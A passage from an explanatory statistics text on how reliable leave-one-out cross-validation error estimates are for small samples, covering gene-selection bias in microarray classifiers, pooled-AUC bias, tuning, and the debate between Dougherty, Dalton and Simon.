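A zero estimate is always too low in this model, because every classifier has a true error rate above zero. A zero is about a thousand times more likely at $m = 4$ than at $m = 1$, so it is good evidence that the classes are far apart, but it is no evidence that this particular sample gave a better classifier than usual. In each row, the chance of a zero estimate is about the same as the chance of no errors in 20 independent tests at the mean error rate, so for this simple procedure the dependence between refits has almost no effect on how to interpret a zero.

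The likely true error rate then depends on which distances were plausible beforehand. If the four distances in the table were equally plausible, the average true error rate would be 14.5% before the data and 4.2% after a zero estimate. Dalton and Yousefi (2015), in *On optimal Bayesian classification and risk estimation under multiple classes*, generalize this approach. They assign prior probabilities to a family of populations, update them with the sample, and average the classifier's error rate over the populations using the updated probabilities. The resulting estimate applies to the particular sample observed, but they warn that with small samples it depends heavily on the prior, and that a prior that misrepresents the population can make the estimate poor.

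Zollanvari (2010), in *Analytic Study of Performance of Error Estimators for Linear Discriminant Analysis*, derived the joint distribution of the estimate and the true error rate for one normal feature without requiring equal variances. His formula for the chance of a zero estimate with ten objects per class is a weighted sum of 121 terms, each made up of two probabilities for a 41-dimensional normal vector. With 20 observations, the expected true error rate and its 95% upper limit barely changed with the estimate. They rose slightly only at the highest estimates, which are rare and come from samples whose class means are close together and may be in the wrong order. An approximation for two features gave similar results, as did a calculation with means and variances taken from the gene activity of 30 breast-cancer patients. Zollanvari concluded that in such small samples the estimate is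 practically useless for predicting the true error rate or setting a limit on it. This holds when the population is known and only the sample is uncertain, but an analyst who does not know the population can still learn from the estimate how hard her problem is.

Complete enumeration gives a similar answer for the histogram rule. A computer lists every possible table of counts with its probability, true error rate and estimate. Ten objects per class in eight cells can form about 378 million tables, but with four cells the zero estimates can be found by hand. Suppose that objects of class A fall into the four cells with probabilities 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%, and objects of class B with the same probabilities in reverse order. The minimum error rate is then 25%. With ten objects per class, and ties and empty cells assigned to A, the estimate is zero in about one sample in 290. The true error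 rate is 25% in 83% of these samples, 30% in 14% and 35% in nearly all the rest.

Braga-Neto plots the expected true error rate against the estimated error rate for a Zipf model with 20 observations and a mean error rate of about 25%. The expected true error rate is higher than the estimate when the estimate is small and lower when the estimate is large. For leave-one-out, the curve is nearly flat, so the expected true error rate is almost the same whatever the estimate.

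Real procedures are more complicated than these models, so the favourable result for Glick's classifier may not hold for them. *Calculating Confidence Intervals for Prediction Error in Microarray Classification Using Resampling* examines the common practice of calculating a binomial confidence interval from leave-one-out errors as if they were independent tests. In its simulations, these intervals contained the true error rate far less often than they should. *Which Is Better* compares methods by their 95% upper limits for the true error rate. Among the methods that train on the full sample, leave-one-out generally had the highest limits. Splitting the sample and testing on one part did even worse, because it leaves fewer observations for building the classifier.

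Other work also suggests that methods besides leave-one-out give estimates only weakly related to the individual classifier's true error rate. *Estimating misclassification error* reports that Efron and Tibshirani noted that none of the methods they compared, including several forms of the bootstrap, followed the true error rate well from sample to sample.

### Ranking scores pooled across refits

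The results so far concern the share of left-out objects that the refits mislabel. Many medical studies instead report the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive objects above negative ones. Each leave-one-out refit scores only one object, so analysts pool the scores from all the refits before ranking them. Because of this pooling, the artificial score $-p$, where $p$ is the share of positive training objects, had a perfect area of 1. Austin, Pe'er and Korem, in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, also examined how the same shift in class balance affects models that people use.

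The simulated data sets each had at least 250 objects, with 20 random features and random labels, so a fair evaluation would give an average area of 0.5. Logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients had an average pooled area of 0.23. Random forests and a five-nearest-neighbour rule were only slightly too low, both at 0.48. The error is in the opposite direction from the artificial score's because most models rely on the average training label when the features are uninformative, and leaving out a positive object lowers that average.

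A strong penalty makes this worse. In the extreme case, the model gives every object the score $p$. This is the artificial score with its sign reversed, so the pooled area is 0. Austin and colleagues found an average area of 0 under strong penalties and 0.48 under the weakest. An analyst who chooses the penalty by the pooled area will therefore tend to choose one that is too weak.

Their correction removes one more observation from each training set, chosen at random from the class opposite to the left-out object's. If $K$ of the $N$ objects are positive, every refit then has $K-1$ positive and $N-K-1$ negative training objects, so the class balance no longer depends on the left-out object's label. On random data, this brought both the artificial score and logistic regression back to an average of 0.5. Rescaling each refit's scores by its scores on its own training set is simpler but unsafe.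 For one-nearest-neighbour on random labels, it gave areas above 0.8 when one class was rare.

Austin and colleagues then took 49 classification data sets from a public repository and reduced each to 50 objects. For logistic regression, the median area rose from 0.74 with ordinary leave-one-out to 0.81 with the correction. Ordinary leave-one-out gave an area of 0 on several data sets, but the corrected version never gave one below 0.4. When the model received only two summary features, the correction raised the median from 0.73 to 0.77 and the lower quartile from 0.06 to 0.54. The correction made little difference where the model was close to perfect.

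The changes were smaller in re-analyses of published medical data. The area rose from 0.692 to 0.697 for predicting preterm birth, and from 0.817 to 0.833 for predicting side effects of a cancer treatment. For two models of chronic fatigue syndrome, it rose from 0.818 to 0.824 and from 0.796 to 0.817. The true areas for these data sets are unknown, so the higher values alone do not show that the correction is more accurate. The evidence for that comes from the random data, where the true area is known.

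These results are consistent with the identity $E[\mathrm{LOO}] = R_{N-1}$, which concerns error rates. For example, suppose a model gives every object the share of positives in its training set, and 25 of 250 objects are positive. In leave-one-out, the positive objects score 24/249 and the negative ones 25/249. Both scores are far below one half, so every refit predicts "negative". The leave-one-out error rate is 10%, which is also the true error rate if 10% of the population is positive. The pooled area is 0 because every positive object scores below every negative one.

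In leave-one-out, each error involves one object and a classifier that did not train on it. The area under the ROC curve depends on pairs of objects, and in pooled leave-one-out two different classifiers score the members of a pair, each trained on the object that the other scores. Leaving out one positive and one negative object together avoids this, because the same classifier then scores both objects and has trained on neither. The share of pairs in the right order is then an unbiased estimate of the mean area for classifiers trained on $K-1$ positive and $N-K-1$ negative objects. With 25 positive objects among 250, this takes 5,625 refits instead of 250.

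## Zero and near-zero error rates reported from small real data sets

In 2001 and 2002, two research groups reported classifiers that distinguished two types of leukaemia using the activity of only two or three genes, with no leave-one-out errors. Their data came from microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes in one tissue sample. Such studies typically have between 10 and 100 tissue samples, according to *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002). With so few patients, a misleading zero can arise by chance alone, but these zeros arose because the researchers had chosen the genes using all the patients before leaving any out.

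### Choosing the genes before leaving anyone out

An analyst with data on thousands of genes from a few dozen patients usually keeps only a handful of the genes. A common method is to compute a t-value for each gene, which compares the difference between the two class means with the scatter within the classes, and keep the genes with the largest values. If she selects genes once on the full sample and then leaves out patients one at a time, every left-out patient has helped to choose the genes used in the refit. This violates the identity $E[\mathrm{LOO}] = R_{N-1}$'s requirement that the left-out patient be new to the refit.

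The resulting estimate is too low. Suppose a gene has nothing to do with the disease, but the analyst selects it because the ten ill patients in the sample happen to have high values of it. When she leaves out one ill patient, his value is probably high too, because he is one of the ten whose high values led her to select the gene. The other nine still have a high mean, so the refitted classifier correctly labels him as ill. For a new ill patient, the gene would predict no better than chance.

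Simon, Radmacher and colleagues (2003), in *Pitfalls in the Use of DNA Microarray Data*, measured the size of this effect in a simulation. They generated 20 profiles of 6,000 genes from a single distribution and arbitrarily called ten of them class 1 and the other ten class 2. Every classifier therefore has a true error rate of one half. They tested the classifiers in three ways, and Simon (2003), in *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data*, gives the results:

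| Test | Errors among the 20 profiles |
|---|---|
| Training error | 0 in 98.2% of data sets, never more than 1 |
| Leave-one-out after choosing the genes on all 20 profiles | 0 in 90.2% of data sets |
| Leave-one-out with the genes chosen again in each refit | median 11, range 0 to 20 |

A rough calculation explains the high numbers of zeros. The classifier Simon describes in *Myths about the Development and Validation of Predictive Classifiers* is a weighted sum of the ten genes that differ most between the classes. Among 6,000 unrelated genes and ten profiles per class, the ten largest t-values are around 4, which puts the two class means about 1.8 within-class standard deviations apart for each gene. Adding up ten such genes multiplies the separation by $\sqrt{10}$, to almost 6 standard deviations. A profile then falls on the wrong side of a cut-off in the middle about once in 500 cases,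 so about 96% of samples should have no training errors. Leaving one profile out when computing the class means hardly changes this as long as the list of genes stays the same.

Choosing the genes again in each refit removes the bias, and the median number of errors is slightly above the ten expected from guessing. Leaving out one profile leaves nine in its class and ten in the other. The mean of nine profiles tends to be slightly further from the population mean than the mean of ten, so the midpoint between the two class means shifts towards the class of nine, and the left-out profile falls on the wrong side slightly more than half the time. For ten selected genes, the error probability is about 54%, or 10.9 errors out of 20.

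For an analyst with one sample, the range from 0 to 20 is the more important result. If the tests were independent, each extreme would occur in only about one in a million data sets, so the refits' errors must be strongly dependent. A complete leave-one-out calculation can still give a zero estimate for a useless classifier, though far less often than the shortcut does.

### Leukaemia, colon cancer and breast cancer

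Ambroise and McLachlan repeated the published analyses on the leukaemia data, with 72 tissue samples and 7,129 genes, and on a colon data set of 40 tumours and 22 normal samples with 2,000 genes. In one experiment they added genes to a linear classifier one at a time, choosing each by the leave-one-out error. They then estimated the error rate again by ten-fold cross-validation, choosing the genes from scratch in every refit.

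| Data | Leave-one-out, genes chosen on the full sample | Ten-fold, genes chosen in each refit |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia | 0% with three genes | about 5% |
| Colon | 6.5% with three genes | about 15% with more than seven genes |

The two columns differ in the number of folds as well as in how the genes were chosen. Ambroise and McLachlan preferred ten folds because they found leave-one-out highly variable for these classifiers. Leaving out seven patients instead of one raises the estimate a little, but their other experiments make it unlikely that this explains the gap. They split each data set at random into a training set and a test set 50 times and fitted a support vector machine, a classifier that puts the boundary as far as possible from both classes. The ten-fold estimates were close to the error rates on the test sets. For the colon data, the lowest test error across the numbers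 of genes they tried was 17.5%, with 26 genes.

They also shuffled the class labels of the colon samples at random, 20 times, so that no gene had any connection with the labels. When they chose genes using the full sample, the average leave-one-out error was close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight. The corrected estimates were between 40% and 45%. Someone who guesses labels at random in the proportions 40 to 22 is wrong 46% of the time.

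The underestimate was smaller for leukaemia because its two types are easy to tell apart. Five percent of 72 samples is only three or four errors, and even 72 independent tests without an error would give a 95% upper confidence limit of about 4% on the error rate. So the published zero was not far wrong for leukaemia. But the leave-one-out error was almost as low on the shuffled colon data, so a reader who sees only the zero cannot tell whether the classes are easy to separate.

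Removing difficult cases can have a similar effect. When Ambroise and McLachlan removed six colon samples whose labels were in doubt, the selection bias almost disappeared. They did not find this reassuring, because any classifier should have an error rate near zero once all the difficult cases are gone.

A well-known breast cancer study predicted whether the cancer would spread within five years. Simon reports that among 44 women who stayed free of the disease, the incomplete cross-validation misclassified 12 (27%) and the complete one 18 (41%). The second figure appeared only in the online supplement. The same research group then applied its 70 genes to 234 more patients. *Genomic approaches in the management and treatment of breast cancer* (Chang, Hilsenbeck and Fuqua, 2005) gives a specificity of 53% for this second study, so the genes misclassified 47% of the women with a good outcome.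 The later group also included women whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes, so the comparison is not exact, but 47% is much closer to 41% than to 27%.

Three years after the simulation, Simon (2006) wrote in an editorial that biomedical scientists, statisticians and computer scientists all often overlooked the need to rebuild the classifier from scratch in each refit.

### The best of many useless classifiers

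Gene selection is one case of a more general problem, which also affects tests that are sound individually. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 useless classifiers and tests each of them on ten objects of its own, whose labels come from a fair coin. Each classifier makes no errors with probability $2^{-10}$, or 1 in 1,024. The probability that at least one of them makes no errors is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{1024}\right)^{1000} = 62\%.$$

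If she reports only the best classifier, she will probably report an error rate of zero for a classifier whose true error rate is one half.

The candidates are usually all tested on the same patients. The probability that at least one makes no errors then depends on how many different sets of predictions they produce, not only on how many candidates there are. Ten patients can have 1,024 different sequences of labels, all equally likely to be correct. If the 1,000 classifiers each produce a different set of predictions, the probability is 1000/1024, or 98%. If they all produce the same set, it is 0.1%.

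The same arithmetic applies to genes. With seven patients in each class, a gene unrelated to the classes separates them perfectly with probability $2/\binom{14}{7}$, or 1 in 1,716. Among 6,000 such genes, three or four do so on average, and the probability of finding at least one is 97%. With ten patients in each class, that probability is about 6%, so the classifiers in the simulation needed to combine several genes to reach a training error of zero.

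Larger samples make it less likely that a classifier makes no errors by luck, but this probability falls more slowly for mediocre classifiers than for useless ones. If 1,000 classifiers with a true error rate of 50% are each tested independently on 15 objects, the probability that at least one makes no errors is 3%. If their true error rate is 20%, at least 45 objects are needed to bring that probability below 5%.

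Ambroise and McLachlan's gene-by-gene search was a selection of this kind. They first reduced each data set to 400 genes, so choosing three genes one at a time means comparing $400 + 399 + 398 = 1{,}197$ classifiers by their leave-one-out errors. Each estimate would have been nearly unbiased if the analyst had chosen that set of genes in advance. The lowest estimate is too low on average, because the search tends to pick sets of genes whose estimates happened to be too low.

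### Tuning inside each refit

Most classifiers also have settings that the analyst chooses by trying several values, such as the strength of a penalty on complicated boundaries. If she picks the setting with the lowest leave-one-out error and then reports that error, the estimate is too low for the same reason. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Honest leave-one-out cross-validation for estimating post-tuning generalization error*, call this the plug-in estimate. They propose an "honest" version that treats the tuning as part of the learning procedure:

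1. Set observation $i$ aside.
2. For every candidate setting, compute an ordinary leave-one-out estimate from the other $N-1$ observations. This requires refits without both $i$ and one further observation $j$.
3. Pick the setting with the lowest estimate and use it to train a classifier on all $N-1$ observations.
4. Test this classifier on observation $i$, and repeat the whole process for every $i$.

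The share of errors in step 4 is an unbiased estimate of the procedure's mean error rate at training size $N-1$, with tuning included, because observation $i$ plays no part in choosing the setting. With 100 observations and ten settings, computing it requires leaving out 4,950 pairs and training 49,600 classifiers, compared with 1,000 for the plug-in estimate. Wang and Zou use a faster exact algorithm for support vector machines, which reduces the computation from the order of $N^5$ to $N^4$.

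They tested both estimates on simulated data with 20 features, choosing among ten settings of a support vector machine and repeating each experiment 500 times. All figures are percentages:

| $N$ | Mean error rate | Honest, average | Plug-in, average | Honest, root-mean-square error | Plug-in, root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27.06 | 27.11 | 24.37 | 6.13 | 5.95 |
| 200 | 24.40 | 24.39 | 22.69 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
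| 300 | 23.47 | 23.36 | 22.19 | 3.00 | 2.92 |

The honest estimate has almost no bias, as the identity predicts, but it varies more between samples, so in a typical sample it is no closer to the true error rate. Wang and Zou found much the same on a public benchmark of 495,141 observations. They drew training samples of 100 and used the remaining observations to measure the error rate. The honest estimate averaged 30.3% and the plug-in estimate 26.7%, against a true figure of 30.4%, but the plug-in estimate again had the smaller root-mean-square error.

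The plug-in bias of two or three percentage points is also much smaller than the bias from choosing genes on the full sample, which was nearly 50 points in the simulation by Simon and colleagues. Ten neighbouring settings of one classifier make similar predictions, so the lowest of their ten error estimates is not much lower than the others. With thousands of unrelated genes to choose from, there are far more ways to fit the labels by chance. Repeating the tuning in each refit therefore matters less than repeating the gene selection, unless the analyst tries very many settings.

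### Fifty patients out of 295

A complete leave-one-out calculation removes the bias, but the simulations and exact calculations in the previous section showed little correlation between its result and the true error rate of the classifier being assessed. Dougherty and Dalton describe a study that tests this on data from real patients.

The data are gene measurements from the breast tumours of 295 patients, 115 with a good prognosis and 180 with a poor one. The researchers kept the 2,000 genes that varied most. They then drew 50 patients at random, selected ten genes by t-test, fitted a linear classifier and computed its leave-one-out error estimate. They took the classifier's error rate on the other 245 patients as its true error rate. After repeating this 10,000 times, they plotted the true error rates against the estimates. The estimates varied widely, but the line that best predicted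 the true error rate from the estimate was practically flat, so samples with low estimates had not produced noticeably better classifiers than samples with high ones.

Real tumours have correlated genes and irregular distributions, so this result answers the objection that the lack of correlation might occur only in simulated populations. However, all 10,000 samples come from the same 295 patients, and any two samples share eight or nine patients on average. The repetitions therefore describe this one pool very precisely, but they are not 10,000 separate experiments. The study also used only one classification rule and one sample size.

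The finite pool also distorts the relation. If a fixed classifier mislabels 59 of the 295 patients (20%), and a sample of 50 contains none of the 59, all of them are among the other 245 and the test error is 24%. If the sample contains 20 of them, the test error is only 16%. The test error thus falls by about 0.2 percentage points for each point the sample error rises. In the study the classifier changed from sample to sample, so the effect is less clear-cut, but it still lowers the slope of the line. A weak positive relation in the wider population could therefore look like no relation, though a strong one would still have been visible.

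Leave-one-out estimates may still indicate how hard a problem is. The flat line does not rule this out, because every sample in the study came from the same problem. Ambroise and McLachlan's corrected estimates were about 5% for leukaemia and 15% for colon cancer, and tests on separate patients also found a higher error rate for colon cancer.

### The dispute over small samples

Dougherty and Dalton call leave-one-out estimates of this kind "worthless". They imagine the statistician Harold Cramér thinking of a classifier for prostate cancer while sailing off Stockholm. Where the classifier came from does not matter, they argue, as long as its error rate is small, so a paper that proposes a classifier should be judged by its evidence about the error rate. If the paper estimates this rate by a method whose accuracy is unknown for the data at hand, they consider the result scientifically meaningless.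 In small samples, bounds that hold for every population are too loose to establish that accuracy, so Dougherty and Dalton conclude that researchers must state assumptions about the population.

Simon defends complete leave-one-out as an estimate of the error rate of the algorithm that builds the classifier, not of one specific classifier. Chang and colleagues agree and add that independent validation remains important, especially when the training sample is small. In their study of 24 breast cancer patients, a 92-gene classifier correctly predicted the response to the drug docetaxel for 21 of them in a complete cross-validation. They then tested it on six further patients. Even if it had been right about all six, the 95% upper limit on its error rate would be 39%.

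Chang and colleagues warn that a cross-validated error rate of 15% from 50 patients has a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 27%. That is about the interval for 50 independent tests, and the dependence between refits can make the real uncertainty larger. In a simulation in Simon's slides, with 40 cases and ten genes selected from 5,000, the true error rate was 7.8% and the leave-one-out estimate averaged 9.2%, closer to the true rate than any of the other methods. But the estimate's standard deviation was 11.5 percentage points, about what six independent tests would give. With 40 independent tests, it would be 4.6 points.

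Simon presented these figures to refute the belief that splitting the sample is better. Training on half the cases and testing on the other half gave an average estimate of 34.5%, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points. Much of the difference arises because a classifier trained on 20 cases is worse than one trained on 40. The simulation supports his preference for leave-one-out when the sample is small and fixed, but it does not show that a single leave-one-out result is reliable.

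Molinaro, Simon and Pfeiffer (2005), in *Prediction error estimation*, objected that an earlier assessment by Braga-Neto and Dougherty had not included feature selection in the resampling, so its conclusions did not apply to data with thousands of features. The objection was fair, but it does not apply to the later simulations by Hanczar and colleagues, which included feature selection.

Both sides accept that an independent test set gives a trustworthy estimate. Dougherty and Dalton quote a bound that holds for any population. With $m$ test objects, the root-mean-square error is at most $1/(2\sqrt{m})$, or 5 percentage points for 100 objects. It is reasonable to call a small-sample estimate "worthless" if someone uses it to judge one particular classifier, and the results for the 295 tumours support this. The word is too strong if a laboratory only wants to know whether its method is promising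 enough to justify collecting data from more patients. A complete leave-one-out estimate can help with that decision, as the difference between leukaemia and colon cancer suggests, provided that the laboratory doesn't use the same estimate to choose among many methods.

They differ most when no further patients are available. Dougherty and Dalton would then use a Bayesian estimate of the kind that Dalton and Yousefi describe. For features that fall into a fixed number of cells, Dalton and Yousefi report that the root-mean-square error of this estimate is at most $1/(2\sqrt{N})$ under mild conditions on the prior. The same bound would apply if all $N$ observations were an independent test set, even though the classifier has trained on them. In their simulation with 16 cells and 30 observations, the root-mean-square error was typically near 5 percentage points for the Bayesian estimate and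 often between 5 and 20 for leave-one-out. But they drew the simulated populations from the same prior that the estimate assumed, and the bound is also an average over that prior, so neither result covers a badly chosen prior.
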